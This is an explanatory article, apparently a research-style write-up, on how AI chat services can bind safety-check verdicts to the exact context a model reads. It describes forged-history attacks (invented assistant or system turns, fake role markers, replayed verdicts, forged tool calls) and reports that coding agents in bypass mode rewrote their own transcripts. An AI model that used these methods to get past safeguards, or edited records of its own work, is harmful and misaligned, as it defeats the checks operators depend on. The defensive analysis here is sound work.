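# Making an AI safety check apply to the exact conversation the model sees

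## How a chat request is assembled and where the safety check happens

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude combines a model with ordinary software that keeps track of the conversation. The model has no memory from one reply to the next, so whenever a user sends a message, the software adds it to the earlier messages and gives the model the whole conversation again.

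Many services also run a safety check, in which a word filter, a small classifier or a second language model examines the request and returns a verdict, such as allow, refuse or escalate to a person. The verdict is useful only if it applies to the text the model reads. Several programs, often belonging to different companies, assemble, copy and forward that text, so the model can end up answering a different conversation from the one the check approved.

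A transcript is the ordered record of a conversation. The context is everything the model receives for one reply, including the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the application), definitions of the tools the model may call, the earlier turns, any attachments and the new message. Binding a verdict to a context means linking them so that the service rejects the verdict if it arrives with any other context.

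Companies rent out their models through an API, an interface that other programs send requests to. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the usual arrangement. The API is stateless by default, meaning that it doesn't keep the conversation between requests, so the developer sends the full history every time. OpenAI also treats each request independently unless the developer uses one of its ways of storing the conversation. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* attributes the design to scalability. Any machine in a data centre can handle any request, because it doesn't need to have handled the earlier ones.

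The drawback is that the service has to trust the client's account of what was said earlier. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that they may write these messages themselves. Developers can have legitimate reasons to do so. An invented exchange can show the model the format a developer wants, and someone who switches providers may want to bring an old conversation along. A service therefore can't treat every assistant turn it didn't produce as an attack.

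### From the browser to the model

When a customer writes to an online shop's refund assistant, the message starts in the client, which is the web page or app the customer is using. The client displays the conversation, and in some designs it also stores the conversation and sends it back with each new message. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 ready-made chatbot plugins installed on more than 10,000 websites. Three held the conversation in a continuous connection between browser and server, and six kept the history on a server. The other eight had the browser send all or part of the history with every request, and none of the eight checked that the returned history matched what the browser had received. The maker of the most widely used of these has since fixed it. When the browser holds the history, the text can change before it reaches the shop's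 own software.

The request then reaches the application server, which belongs to the shop or its chatbot supplier and does most of the assembling. The server adds the system prompt and the tool definitions, such as tools for looking up an order and paying out a refund. It may fetch the returns policy and paste in the relevant paragraph. If the shop stores conversations itself, the server loads the earlier turns from a database called the history store. In a long conversation, it may replace old turns with a summary, a step known as compaction. These changes to the text are all legitimate, so ordinary requests would break a rule that the context must equal what the customer saw on screen.

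A relay, also called a gateway or router, often sits between the application server and the model provider. This machine forwards requests to the provider the shop has chosen and handles the billing. It can rewrite the text of both requests and responses.

The shop can run a safety check on its own server, and the provider can run another when the request arrives. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells checks that it calls guardrails. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a guardrail evaluates the input and then, if the input passes, the model's response. OpenAI offers a toolkit for agents, which are programs where a model acts through tools. According to OpenAI's documentation, the toolkit's input check runs at the same time as the model by default, but a developer can make the model wait for the check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* adds that in a workflow with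 several agents, the input check runs only for the first one, so text that enters later needs its own check.

The model can't read a list of messages, so the last step is to convert the conversation into a single sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. A prompt template does this, using special control tokens to mark where each message begins and whether its role is system, user, assistant or tool. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, shows two chat models descended from the same base model that use different markers. Changing the template therefore changes what the model reads, even if the list of messages stays the same. The sequence also doesn't record who actually wrote each message, so an assistant message written by the model looks the same as one with the same text that someone else typed under the assistant label.

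The model continues the sequence, and the continuation is the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the application server runs the tool, appends the result and sends the longer conversation along the same path again, so a single customer message may go through it several times. The final reply returns to the client, which adds it to the conversation history. Tampering with replies is therefore as serious as tampering with requests, because if a relay alters a reply, the client stores the altered version and sends it as history on the next turn.

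### A refund that needed approval

In turn 1, the shop's customer asks for a refund on a 240-euro coat. In turn 2, the assistant answers that a refund of this size needs a manager's approval. In turn 3, the customer writes, "Fine, please go ahead." The checker reads all three turns and correctly allows them, because the natural next step is to pass the case to a manager.

Then someone changes turn 2 so that the assistant appears to have told the customer that the refund was approved. The customer's latest message is unchanged, and the verdict is still "allow". But the model receives a conversation in which the natural next step is to pay the refund, and it may well call the refund tool if nothing else prevents it.

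A check outside the transcript may also block a harmful action. The OpenAI guide to human review describes a support agent that pauses order cancellations until a person approves them, and it advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. A refund tool that looked up the manager's decision in the shop's own records would refuse an unapproved refund even if the transcript contained an approval. But much of what an assistant does has no such record to check. If an earlier turn established that the user is a nurse, and the assistant discusses drug doses more freely because of it, the assistant has only the transcript to rely on.

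### Who can alter the text

The customer has the most obvious motive, and how much of the conversation they can change depends on where the history is stored. They control only the new message and its attachments if the server stores the history, but can rewrite every turn, including the assistant's, if the browser does. Kaya and colleagues found that in seven of the eight plugins that sent history from the browser, a visitor could also add messages under the system label, which models are trained to treat as instructions from the developer.

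The business that built the application can write whatever it likes in the system prompt, the tool definitions and both sides of the conversation. To the business, this is simply part of its product. But the model provider's usage rules apply to the business too, so a provider checking for violations can't rely on the business to vouch for the conversation history. The business is therefore a possible tamperer in the provider's check, even though it is a defender in its own.

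Relays and other middleware can access the full request and the full reply. Internet encryption protects a connection from one machine to the next, and a relay is one of those machines. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the relay ends the client's encrypted connection, holds everything in readable form and opens a new connection to the provider. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) reports that roughly 88 percent of mainstream agents use a setup with such a relay.

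It is harder to say how often relays abuse this position. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) caught 9 of 428 relays inserting malicious code, and noted that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between client and model. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays and confirmed no cases of inserted content in 3,332 responses. However, five of those relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. These relays either added text to the context or counted tokens differently, and a customer can't tell which.

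That leaves anyone who can write to the history store. They can change old turns while the turns sit in the database between requests, possibly in many conversations at once, and the customer's screen may still show the original. Administrators are not the only people with this access. For the related case of an agent's long-term memory, *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) lists a compromised plugin with write permission, other users of a shared store, and insiders. Software flaws can also let outsiders in. In *From SQLi to RCE*, Porat (2026) described since-patched flaws in LangGraph, a popular agent framework, that let an outsider insert a false record into the saved state that some applications loaded.

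On a programmer's own computer, a coding agent can itself write to the saved transcript. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which all save their transcripts to disk. Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode. When resuming a session, all three agents loaded a forged record as a genuine user message in eight runs out of eight. They ignored records in the wrong format, so they checked the file's format but not its origin.

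*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) distinguishes changes to stored history from false content that arrives through retrieved documents, such as a planted web page. A planted page adds text to the context without altering any record, so comparing transcripts will not reveal it.

### Three faults behind the same log entry

When the shop checks its records, it finds an allowed request followed by a 240-euro payment. Quite different failures could have produced these entries.

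The checker may not read the history at all. "Fine, please go ahead" is harmless by itself, so a checker that looks only at the newest message will pass it after either version of turn 2. Some products offer this kind of checking as an option. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains how a developer can mark part of a conversation for checking and suggests marking just the latest message. The guardrail then generally skips the other messages. It checks the system prompt only if the developer marks that too, and it doesn't check tool definitions or tool results. In AWS's worked example, the accompanying report lists 39 of 72 characters as checked.

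Cost is the main argument for checking so little. In a stateless design, a checker that reads everything must reread the whole conversation at each check. If it checks at every message, a conversation of n messages takes n(n+1)/2 message readings. For 40 messages that is 820, against 40 for a checker that reads only the newest. Strands Agents' *BedrockGuardrailConfig*, the reference page for another agent toolkit, describes an option to check only the newest message to save time and money, which is off by default. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, an issue abhisekmazumdar filed for the website system Drupal, reports that two plugins received the whole chat but inspected only its final message, with no option to check more. Binding a verdict to the text that was checked doesn't fix this, because the verdict still covers only that text.

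In another case, the checker read all three turns, including the honest turn 2, but the history changed afterwards. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes its usual form in agents, in which a file or web page changes after a program validates it but before the program acts on it. The survey cites one set of countermeasures that cut the rate of such flaws from 12 to 8 percent of runs. The gap between check and use may last milliseconds if a relay sits between the checker and the model. It may last days if a developer uses OpenAI's toolkit to save a paused run, wait for a person's approval and resume from the saved state. Checks that have already run don't cover edits made to that state in the meantime.

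An old verdict can also be attached to a new history. Suppose the checker issues its verdict as a small record that travels with the conversation, so that the service doesn't have to reread 40 messages. On Monday the checker allows the unaltered transcript. On Tuesday a request arrives with the altered turn 2 and Monday's record attached. The record is genuine, but the checker never saw the altered text. This is a replay, which means presenting something genuine in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Moving the checker right next to the model would close the time gap in the previous case, but it doesn't prevent a replay if the service accepts the old record in place of a fresh check.

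### Hashes, tags, signatures and authenticated encryption

To detect a changed history or a replayed verdict, a service has to check whether two texts are the same, and often whether a text came from its apparent source. There are four standard tools for these checks.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, even the smallest edit gives a different one, and finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible. Anyone can compute a hash, so a match proves that two pieces of data are equal but not who produced them. If the shop stores the hash of turn 2 beside the turn itself, whoever edits the turn can replace the hash too. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) tested such a check on conversation histories. The check caught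 every session with a falsified history, but according to the paper, this guarantee holds only if the hash depends on a secret key and is stored where the tamperer can't reach it.

One way to make an authentication tag, also called a MAC (message authentication code), is to use a hash that depends on a secret key. The server computes tag = MAC(k, m) from the key k and the message m, then later recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. Without k, nobody can produce a valid tag for an altered message. Only key holders can verify a tag, but any of them can also make one, so a tag can't prove which of them made it. The protection therefore depends on who holds the key. If the shop keeps the key on its own server, it can detect a customer's edit to turn 2, but the tag doesn't protect the provider against the shop. A tag alone also doesn't show whether a transcript is current, so Monday's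 transcript with Monday's tag still verifies on Tuesday.

A digital signature uses two keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify the signature but can't create one. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. The standard security requirement, which Xie and colleagues restate, is that even an attacker who can obtain signatures on messages of their choosing must be unable to forge one on a new message. *Rewriting the Response Path* proposes that the model provider sign the parts of a reply that lead to actions, and that a small program on the user's side verify the signature before the agent acts. The relay can still read those parts, but it can't change them unnoticed.

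Authenticated encryption keeps data secret and detects changes to it. Only holders of the secret key can decrypt the data or verify that it is unchanged. If even one bit has been altered, decryption fails instead of returning corrupted text. This suits a service that needs a client to carry data the client shouldn't read. Most modern versions also accept "associated data", which stays readable but is protected against alteration in the same way. For example, if a service encrypts a record with the conversation's ID as associated data, decryption fails when the service tries to open the record with another conversation's ID.

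## What forged histories have done to deployed systems

In March 2025, Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem of Microsoft reported that almost every model they tested behaved differently when given an altered conversation history. Their method, the Context Compliance Attack, needs no optimised wording and simply adds an invented assistant turn offering help with something the model would normally refuse.

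The test covered 11 tasks, ranging from a rant full of swearing to instructions for making drugs and weapons. Each model had up to five tries at a task, and one success was enough. The researchers checked the outputs by hand. Microsoft published a table of results for 20 models on ten of the tasks. Eighteen models produced the restricted content for at least six tasks, and eight of those did so for all ten. The other two, both versions of Meta's older Llama 2 model, never produced it.

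Counting the best of five tries makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. A model that complied one time in five would count as a success about two thirds of the time. Russinovich and Salem write that most tasks succeeded on the first try, so this probably didn't change the results much. A bigger problem is that they don't report how the models answered the same requests without the invented turn. Some tasks, such as a story in which one man cuts another with a blade, may not have needed a forged history.

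ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were not vulnerable, because both kept the conversation on their own servers. GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used at the time, produced the restricted content for nine of the ten tasks when the testers supplied the history. So server-side storage protected ChatGPT's users, even though the model itself was as easy to mislead as most others.

Russinovich and Salem proposed two remedies. A provider can keep the history on its server, although storing every chat is expensive. Or it can sign the history and check the signature when the client sends it back, which Russinovich and Salem consider more scalable. Neither remedy works for a model that people download and run themselves, because those users control everything the model reads. Such a model would have to reject unsigned history itself, which would mean changing how it processes its input.

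Storing the history on a server also doesn't stop a user from typing something that looks like a history. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, put imitations of earlier turns inside a single new message. When they asked GPT-3.5 to repeat its last reply, it repeated the invented one in up to 98 percent of trials. In another experiment they edited the history directly, and two invented turns raised the rate at which Vicuna, a small open model, agreed with stereotypes from 7 to 69 percent. These models are now obsolete, but imitation still works on later ones. Giovanny and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which forged role markers inside a tool's output raised the attack success rate from 5 to 32 percent.

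### Chatbots on thousands of websites

The fullest evidence from live websites comes from the 17 chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied. They searched the plugin marketplace of WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and got 116 results. Seven remained after they excluded plugins with fewer than 50 installations, those without a language model and several other kinds. They found ten more through search engines and product comparisons. They left out large customer-service systems such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they considered less prone to these flaws, so the results apply to the cheaper products that small organisations tend to use.

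The researchers searched an August 2024 snapshot of the public web, covering 38 million domains, and found 10,417 sites that used the plugins. About 8,000 of them used one of the eight plugins that accepted unverified history from the browser. When the researchers visited 200 randomly chosen sites from the full list, the chatbot worked on 125. At that rate, about 5,000 of the 8,000 would have had a working chatbot that accepted a forged history.

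The researchers found the flaw by installing each plugin on their own test site and inspecting the traffic between browser and server. Site owners would have had trouble noticing forged assistant or system messages, because none of the eight plugins showed them in its dashboard. The dashboards displayed the chatbot's original greeting even if a visitor had overwritten it, and they omitted system messages. With three of the plugins, the forged messages did appear in the model provider's logs, but an owner would have had to know to look there.

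The researchers then sent forged messages to chatbots on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, to try to get each one to reveal its system prompt. A plain question worked on 1 percent of the sites, a forged system message on 56 percent, and a forged assistant message on 55 percent. But the forged messages contained instructions to reveal the prompt and the plain question didn't, so some of the increase may come from the wording.

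The researchers removed this problem with controlled experiments. They built a simulated shop chatbot, ran it with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and sent the same instructions under different role labels, ten times for each combination. The user label is the baseline because any visitor can write under it. The table shows how often the instructions worked on average. The loose system prompt told the chatbot to act as a sales agent, and the strict one also told it to refuse unrelated tasks.

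| What the message asked for | System prompt | Sent as user | Sent as assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Loose | 28% | 41% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Strict | 0% | 38% |
| Write computer code | Loose | 10% | 59% |
| Write computer code | Strict | 0% | 38% |
| Misuse a notification tool | Loose | 37% | 48% |
| Misuse a notification tool | Strict | 38% | 67% |

In the first two tasks, the strict prompt stopped all of the visitor's own messages, but the same text still worked in 38 percent of runs when it appeared to come from the assistant. Even when the system prompt explicitly prohibited coding, 15 percent of the forged assistant messages worked. Only OpenAI's models accepted extra system messages. With the loose prompt, a forged system message made them write code in 98 percent of runs, compared with none when the message was labeled as the user's. These rates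 are more informative than the three- to eightfold increase that Kaya and colleagues report, because a ratio can't be calculated when the baseline is zero.

The tool task is the closest to the shop's refund. The message was meant to make the chatbot post a suspicious link in a channel that the whole company could read. A strict system prompt didn't help, and results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Google's models misused the tool in nearly every run whichever label the message had, so forging the history added almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 misused it in none of 30 runs when the instructions were labeled as the user's and in all 30 when they were labeled as the assistant's.

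Kaya and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models to give system messages priority over user messages, using examples that assume the labels are correct. *Trojan Horse Prompting* (Duan and Qian, 2025) explains its results on a Google image model in a similar way, arguing that safety training makes models cautious about user messages but not about messages presented as their own earlier replies.

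The researchers told the plugin makers about the flaw in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved its message handling to the server. Another maker replied that some of its features depended on modifying messages, and added a warning to its logs instead. In April 2025, the seven plugins without a fix were on about 5,700 sites.

### False records and newer models

The forged messages in those experiments contained instructions, but the altered turn in the refund example contains a false statement about what happened, which a model might treat differently.

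In mid-2026, *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* tested three models by replacing one of the assistant's answers with a falsehood and checking whether the model affirmed it over the next 11 turns. GPT-5.4 Mini never did, Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite did in 0.1 percent of turns, and GLM-4.5-Air did in 2.5 percent. The paper also reports rates of up to 94 percent, but for attacks in the current message, which don't falsify any earlier turn.

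The low rates are less reassuring than they look, because the models could use general knowledge to reject falsehoods that contradicted facts such as one plus one equals two. A model can't use its training to check whether a manager approved a particular refund.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It tested forged records in an agent's memory that implied the agent had already carried out a required safety step. The forgeries succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time on GPT models, compared with 44 percent on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. An existing filter had stopped all the cruder forgeries, but it made almost no difference once the attacker reworded them. The paper concludes that the threat grows as models improve. Three models are limited evidence for that, but the results suggest that a more capable model isn't safer by default.

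Some providers block one version of the attack, in which the caller writes the beginning of the model's next reply. According to Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro, OpenAI and AWS Bedrock reject requests that end with an assistant message. This doesn't stop a caller from inventing a turn earlier in the conversation. Models that people run themselves have no provider to reject such requests, and *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found none that fully resisted prewritten openings.

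A model might also recognise that it didn't write a turn attributed to it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested this with harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model preferred independent or blockbuster games. They inserted text that argued for the option the model usually rejected, then asked whether any of its earlier output came from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the insertions in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on their position, and raised no false alarms.

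Recognising a forgery and resisting it were largely separate. When an entire earlier turn was forged, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without flagging the turn in 28 percent of trials. In another 4 percent, it flagged the turn but still went along with it.

The ability was also unreliable outside this setting. Opus 4.5 did little better than chance on ordinary chat logs, and when Opus 4.6 reviewed programming work, it misidentified most of its own successful attempts as not its own. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues from the same team, reports that models rarely mention tampering unless someone asks. A service that relied on the model to report forgeries would miss most of them and might also reject genuine history.

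### Forged tool calls that bypass the model

A transcript can also contain tool calls and their results, and some software acts on these directly. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* explains that the toolkit treats the history as trusted input. In the Python version, if the most recent message contains a tool call, the agent runs that tool without calling the model first. The documentation says developers should treat any history from a source they don't control as untrusted.

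In August 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) disclosed a flaw of this kind in the company's managed agent service. A logged-in user could run any tool the developer had set up for the agent, bypassing the model and the associated security controls. In the shop's case, a forged refund call could pay out the 240 euros without the model reading the conversation, and a safety check that runs as part of the model's turn wouldn't run either.

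An entry in NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes another case, in which the server did try to remove forged tool calls but chose which message to inspect before it had finished cleaning up the history. If the cleanup removed the last message, an uninspected tool call could take its place and run. Tools that required separate approval did not run this way.

But approval only helps if it applies to the action that follows. *CoreBreak*, trackr.live's comparison of three agent systems with flaws of this type, describes an approval record that, before a fix, couldn't by itself prove that the tool call that ran was the one presented for approval. An unbound verdict has the same weakness.

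### Genuine verdicts on edited conversations

The customer chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator, is the closest public case of a system accepting a safety verdict with a changed history. The security firm Pen Test Partners published its findings in December 2025. According to CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, the browser sent the whole conversation with every turn, and some messages carried a signature showing they had passed the content checks. But the server verified only the latest message, according to hapticpaper's *Eurostar AI vulnerability* (2026). A visitor could therefore edit earlier messages, and the check would still pass if the newest one was harmless. The testers used this to get past the chatbot's topic limits and obtain its system prompt.

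The consequences were small. City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that Eurostar has fixed the flaws, and that the company says the chatbot never had access to customer accounts. A developer of the security testing tool Promptfoo, writing as mldangelo, argued that most of the findings weren't vulnerabilities because the testers hadn't demonstrated any harm, such as access to someone else's data. That is a reasonable objection to the findings' severity, but the check was faulty regardless of what the chatbot could do, and the fault would have mattered a great deal if Eurostar had later let the chatbot change bookings.

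Even the Eurostar case isn't quite the replay from the refund example, because the signature covered a single message rather than a whole transcript, and the server wrongly treated it as clearance for everything before it. None of the studies here measured how often anyone has reused a genuine verdict on a changed history outside a test, or how often anyone other than a researcher has forged a history. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that these attacks don't happen, since the eight plugins' dashboards didn't show the forged messages that researchers sent.

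The effect on separate safety checkers is also largely unmeasured. Microsoft recommends input and output filters as an extra layer against forged turns but gives no figures, and Kaya and colleagues tested the models without a separate checker. A checker that reads the whole conversation might refuse some forged histories because of their content. But the altered refund conversation would probably pass, because it is ordinary for a customer to ask for a refund the shop has already approved.

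## What a verdict must cover to fit one exact context

A service can compare hashes to detect that a conversation has changed since the check, even if nothing in it looks wrong. Giovanny and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on stored chat histories. It caught all 126 altered sessions for each model and raised no false alarms, while filters for suspicious patterns flagged 35 to 50 percent of harmless sessions. A perfect score is expected when comparing hashes, and the harder problem is deciding what to include in the hash.

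### The verdict record

The checker computes one hash for the whole context:

c = H(canonical form of the system prompt, tool definitions, model, settings, all turns and attachment hashes)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The canonical form is one agreed sequence of bytes for a given transcript, so two machines with the same conversation get the same c. Each attachment is included as its own hash, so even a long PDF adds only 32 bytes.

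The checker then issues a verdict record with an authentication tag:

record = (result, c, policy version, checker version)

tag = MAC(k, record)

The checker and the server that runs the model share the secret key k, which clients and relays don't have. If the checker and the model belong to different companies, the checker can sign the record instead, so that only the checker can create verdicts.

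Just before generation, the server recomputes c from what the model will receive. It accepts the record only if the tag is valid, the two values of c match, the result is "allow" and both versions are current.

The policy version matters because a shop may tighten its rules after a check. Similarly, *KNOX* (2026) describes a hardware-protected sandbox for AI agents that signs the policy together with the inputs it came from, so that nobody can later swap in a more permissive policy. The checker version lets a company reject old verdicts after it fixes a blind spot in the checker.

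Other designs add more fields. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), each party that confirms a precondition for an agent's action signs the request's identifier, its own identity, an expiry time and the confirmed facts as a single unit, so evidence collected for one request is invalid for any other. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) also ties a context to the user or agent it belongs to. A chat service with many customers needs this because two customers can have identical conversations. Verdict records also need an expiry time and sometimes a single-use limit, which a later section covers.

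The settings that belong in c are less obvious, but a feature Anthropic built for another purpose gives a useful starting list. Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* explains how developers can use the feature to find out why a request no longer matches the previous one, which matters because Anthropic charges less for repeated text. The feature stores hashes and compares the model, system prompt, tools and messages. It also treats several other settings as affecting the prompt, including tool choice, thinking and output format. Tool choice illustrates the risk, because a developer can use it to force the model to call a particular tool.

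The feature isn't a safety check. It never blocks a request, and in a very long conversation it may return "unavailable" instead of locating a change. A server that verifies verdicts would have to reject a request it couldn't fully compare.

Where the server recomputes c also matters. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) defines context binding as the requirement that a proof made for one context fail to verify for another, and notes that this doesn't stop the context from changing between approval and action. If the shop compares the hashes on its own server and then sends the request through a relay, the relay can still alter the text, so the comparison has to happen on the model's side of the relay.

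### The refund conversation with hash values

Suppose the checker reads the original three turns on Monday and issues a record in which c is 7c1e. The table shows what happens on Tuesday when the same record arrives with different contexts. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| What the model would receive | Recomputed c | Monday's record |
|---|---|---|
| The three turns and settings that the checker read | 7c1e | Accepted |
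| The same, but turn 2 now reports that the refund was approved | e94b | Rejected |
| The original turns, but the refund tool's limit is 500 euros instead of 100 | 30d8 | Rejected |
| The original turns, but a setting forces a call to the refund tool | a572 | Rejected |

The customer can't repair the record by replacing 7c1e with e94b. The tag would no longer fit, and making a new one requires k.

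Rejecting the record may not keep the altered turn 2 from reaching the model. If the server then asks for a fresh verdict, the checker will read the altered turn and probably allow it, and the new record will match the altered conversation. Binding a verdict guarantees that the checker and the model work from the same text, but that text may still contain a forged turn. To refuse the forgery, the service also needs evidence of what the assistant wrote, which it can get by storing the conversation itself, signing the history or linking the turns by hash.

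The record also stops matching an honest conversation as it continues. Once the assistant has replied and the customer has written again, the context is longer and c is different, so each reply needs its own verdict. The server could recompute the old c from the first three turns, confirm that they haven't changed, and send the checker only the new ones. This would save time but have the same weakness as checking only the newest message.

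### Checking and answering from one copy

A service that runs both the checker and the model can avoid verdict records. It assembles the context once, stores it in memory as immutable bytes, and passes those same bytes first to the checker and then to the model. Because the verdict never leaves the service, there is no key to protect and no old record to reuse.

The copy of the conversation has to be unchangeable. Programs usually hold a conversation as a list that several parts of the code can modify. If a plugin adds a retrieved document to that list after the check, the model receives text that was never checked. Turning the list into fixed bytes before the check prevents this.

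The order of events also matters. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) distinguishes between systems that decide and act in one indivisible step and "split" systems, where something can change between the decision and the action. A monitor that runs alongside an action and interrupts it still counts as split. By that definition, the default in OpenAI's agent toolkit is also split, because the input check and the model run at the same time. Even if both read the same bytes, the model may start work before the verdict arrives.

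This is the best design for a model provider that checks its own traffic. It doesn't help the shop, whose copy has to leave its server and may pass through a relay. It also doesn't suit an approval that takes a person two days, because few services would keep a conversation in memory that long. In those cases the verdict has to travel separately from the text, and the quality of the canonical form matters.

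### How hashes disagree about equal conversations and agree about different ones

A canonical form should prevent two kinds of error. If different conversations give the same hash, the model can answer text that nobody checked. This is much worse than the other error, in which equal conversations give different hashes and the server rejects a valid verdict. That rejection requires an extra check and may annoy the customer.

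Most services send conversations as JSON, a text format made up of named fields. Field order has no meaning in JSON, so one program may write a message's role before its text and another may write the text first, which gives the same message a different hash. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (RFC 8785), sets out rules to remove such differences. Programs must sort the field names, remove the spaces between elements and write each number in one fixed way. They must also keep lists in their original order, which is essential for a list of turns.

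Harmless changes are common. Anthropic warns developers about timestamps in the system prompt, tools that arrive in a different order, and assistant turns that a program formats differently when it sends them back. Sorting field names would remove some of these differences, but a reordered tool list is a real change because the model receives the tools in that order.

Duplicate field names are more dangerous. A tool call might contain a refund limit twice, first as 100 and then as 500. Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last, so the checker could read 100 while the refund tool receives 500. RFC 8785 forbids duplicates, but the rule helps only if the program rejects the message on arrival, since many JSON readers silently discard one of the values before canonicalisation.

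Large numbers can cause a false match even when everyone follows the rules for writing them. RFC 8785 uses a standard number format that can't represent every whole number above 9,007,199,254,740,991. Order numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 both become the first of the two, so requests to refund two different orders would have the same hash. RFC 8785 recommends storing long numbers as text. It also warns against interpreting that text and writing it back, because a program may turn "055" into "55", which changes the hash even though nobody tampered with the message.

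Another false match arises if a service joins the messages before hashing without marking where each one begins. Suppose the assistant writes "A manager must decide." and the customer replies "Approved." An assistant message that reads "A manager must decide.Approved." followed by an empty customer message produces the same joined text, so the hash is the same even though the approval has moved from the customer to the assistant. To prevent this, the service can put each field's type and length in front of it. The field names and quotation marks in JSON also keep the boundaries clear.

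Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, can represent some characters in more than one way. The "é" in "café" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two forms look identical on screen but have different bytes, and RFC 8785 leaves the text as it is, so their hashes differ too. This is safer because a model may split the two forms into different tokens. If a service merged the forms for hashing but gave the model the original text, one hash would cover two different inputs.

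The same trade-off applies to more extensive clean-up. *CAVA* (2026) attaches approvals for agent actions to canonical fingerprints instead of the raw text of a command. Its software strips common wrappers and resolves aliases, so an approval remains valid despite trivial differences in how a tool presents the same action. This reduces false rejections. But the fingerprint doesn't reflect any difference that the clean-up removes, so a mistake in the clean-up could let an approval for one action cover another.

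The content behind a link can change while its address stays the same. If a customer attaches a link to a receipt, a hash of the address will still match after someone replaces the receipt. The service should download the file once, hash its contents and give that same copy to the checker and the model. A provider may also offer a model name that always points to its newest model, so c should contain the exact version.

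### Hashing the messages or the tokens

A service can compute c from the list of messages or from the final sequence of tokens. The difference matters when a message contains text that imitates the markers between turns.

The customer could write one message that includes a fake assistant-turn marker followed by "Your refund is approved." The checker sees a single customer message in the list. If the software that produces the tokens treats the fake marker as real, the model sees a separate assistant turn. The message hash is the same for the checker and the server, even though the model reads a different conversation from the one the checker read.

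Hashing the tokens covers exactly what the model reads, including anything the prompt template adds. It has several practical drawbacks, however:

- Usually only the company that runs the model can compute the hash.
- The hash changes whenever the company updates the template or the software that splits text into tokens.
- Images need a separate hash, because they don't become ordinary text tokens.
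- The checker is often a different model with its own tokens, so it never reads the sequence that the hash covers.

The last of these is the most serious. A token hash proves what the model received, but someone still has to show that the checker read an equivalent text.

For most services, hashing the messages is therefore more practical, provided c also includes the versions of the template and the token software. The service must also ensure that markers typed by a user remain ordinary text. Giovanny and colleagues cite a recommendation to strip role tags and delimiters from incoming content instead of filtering for suspicious phrases. A service that does this should strip them before the check, so the checker and the model both get the cleaned version. It can also log the token hash in case it later needs to investigate what the model read.

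### When the checker reads only part of the context

A matching hash doesn't prove that the checker read everything the hash covers. Suppose the customer has pasted in a long product manual, bringing the refund conversation to 60,000 tokens, but the checker can take only 8,000. If its software silently drops the oldest text, the checker reads 13 percent of the conversation and may miss turn 2. The surrounding program then hashes the full conversation and puts that hash in the record. The server recomputes the same hash and accepts the verdict.

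TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, has had a related problem with incomplete messages. A website can tell a browser to store a login cookie and add the word "secure", which forbids the browser from sending the cookie over an unencrypted connection. *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2014) showed that an attacker could cut the connection just before that word. Every byte the browser had received was genuine, but it stored the cookie without the protection. TLS sends a signal when a connection ends properly, but some browsers ignored its absence.

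The simplest defence is for the safety checker to refuse to issue "allow" when the context is too long. Alternatively, the checker's software can compute the hash c from the text that remains after any cutting. If text was cut, c won't match the server's hash of the full context, so the incomplete check causes a visible rejection instead of going unnoticed.

A checker could also read a long conversation in overlapping pieces and list those pieces in the record. This covers all the text, but it can miss a meaning that depends on several pieces. Giovanny and colleagues found that a false premise spread over individually harmless fragments got past every layer of their verification. A piecewise check should therefore be recorded with a different result from a check of the whole conversation, so that the server can require a full reading before it pays a refund.

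### How TLS fixes a transcript, and two attacks on what it left out

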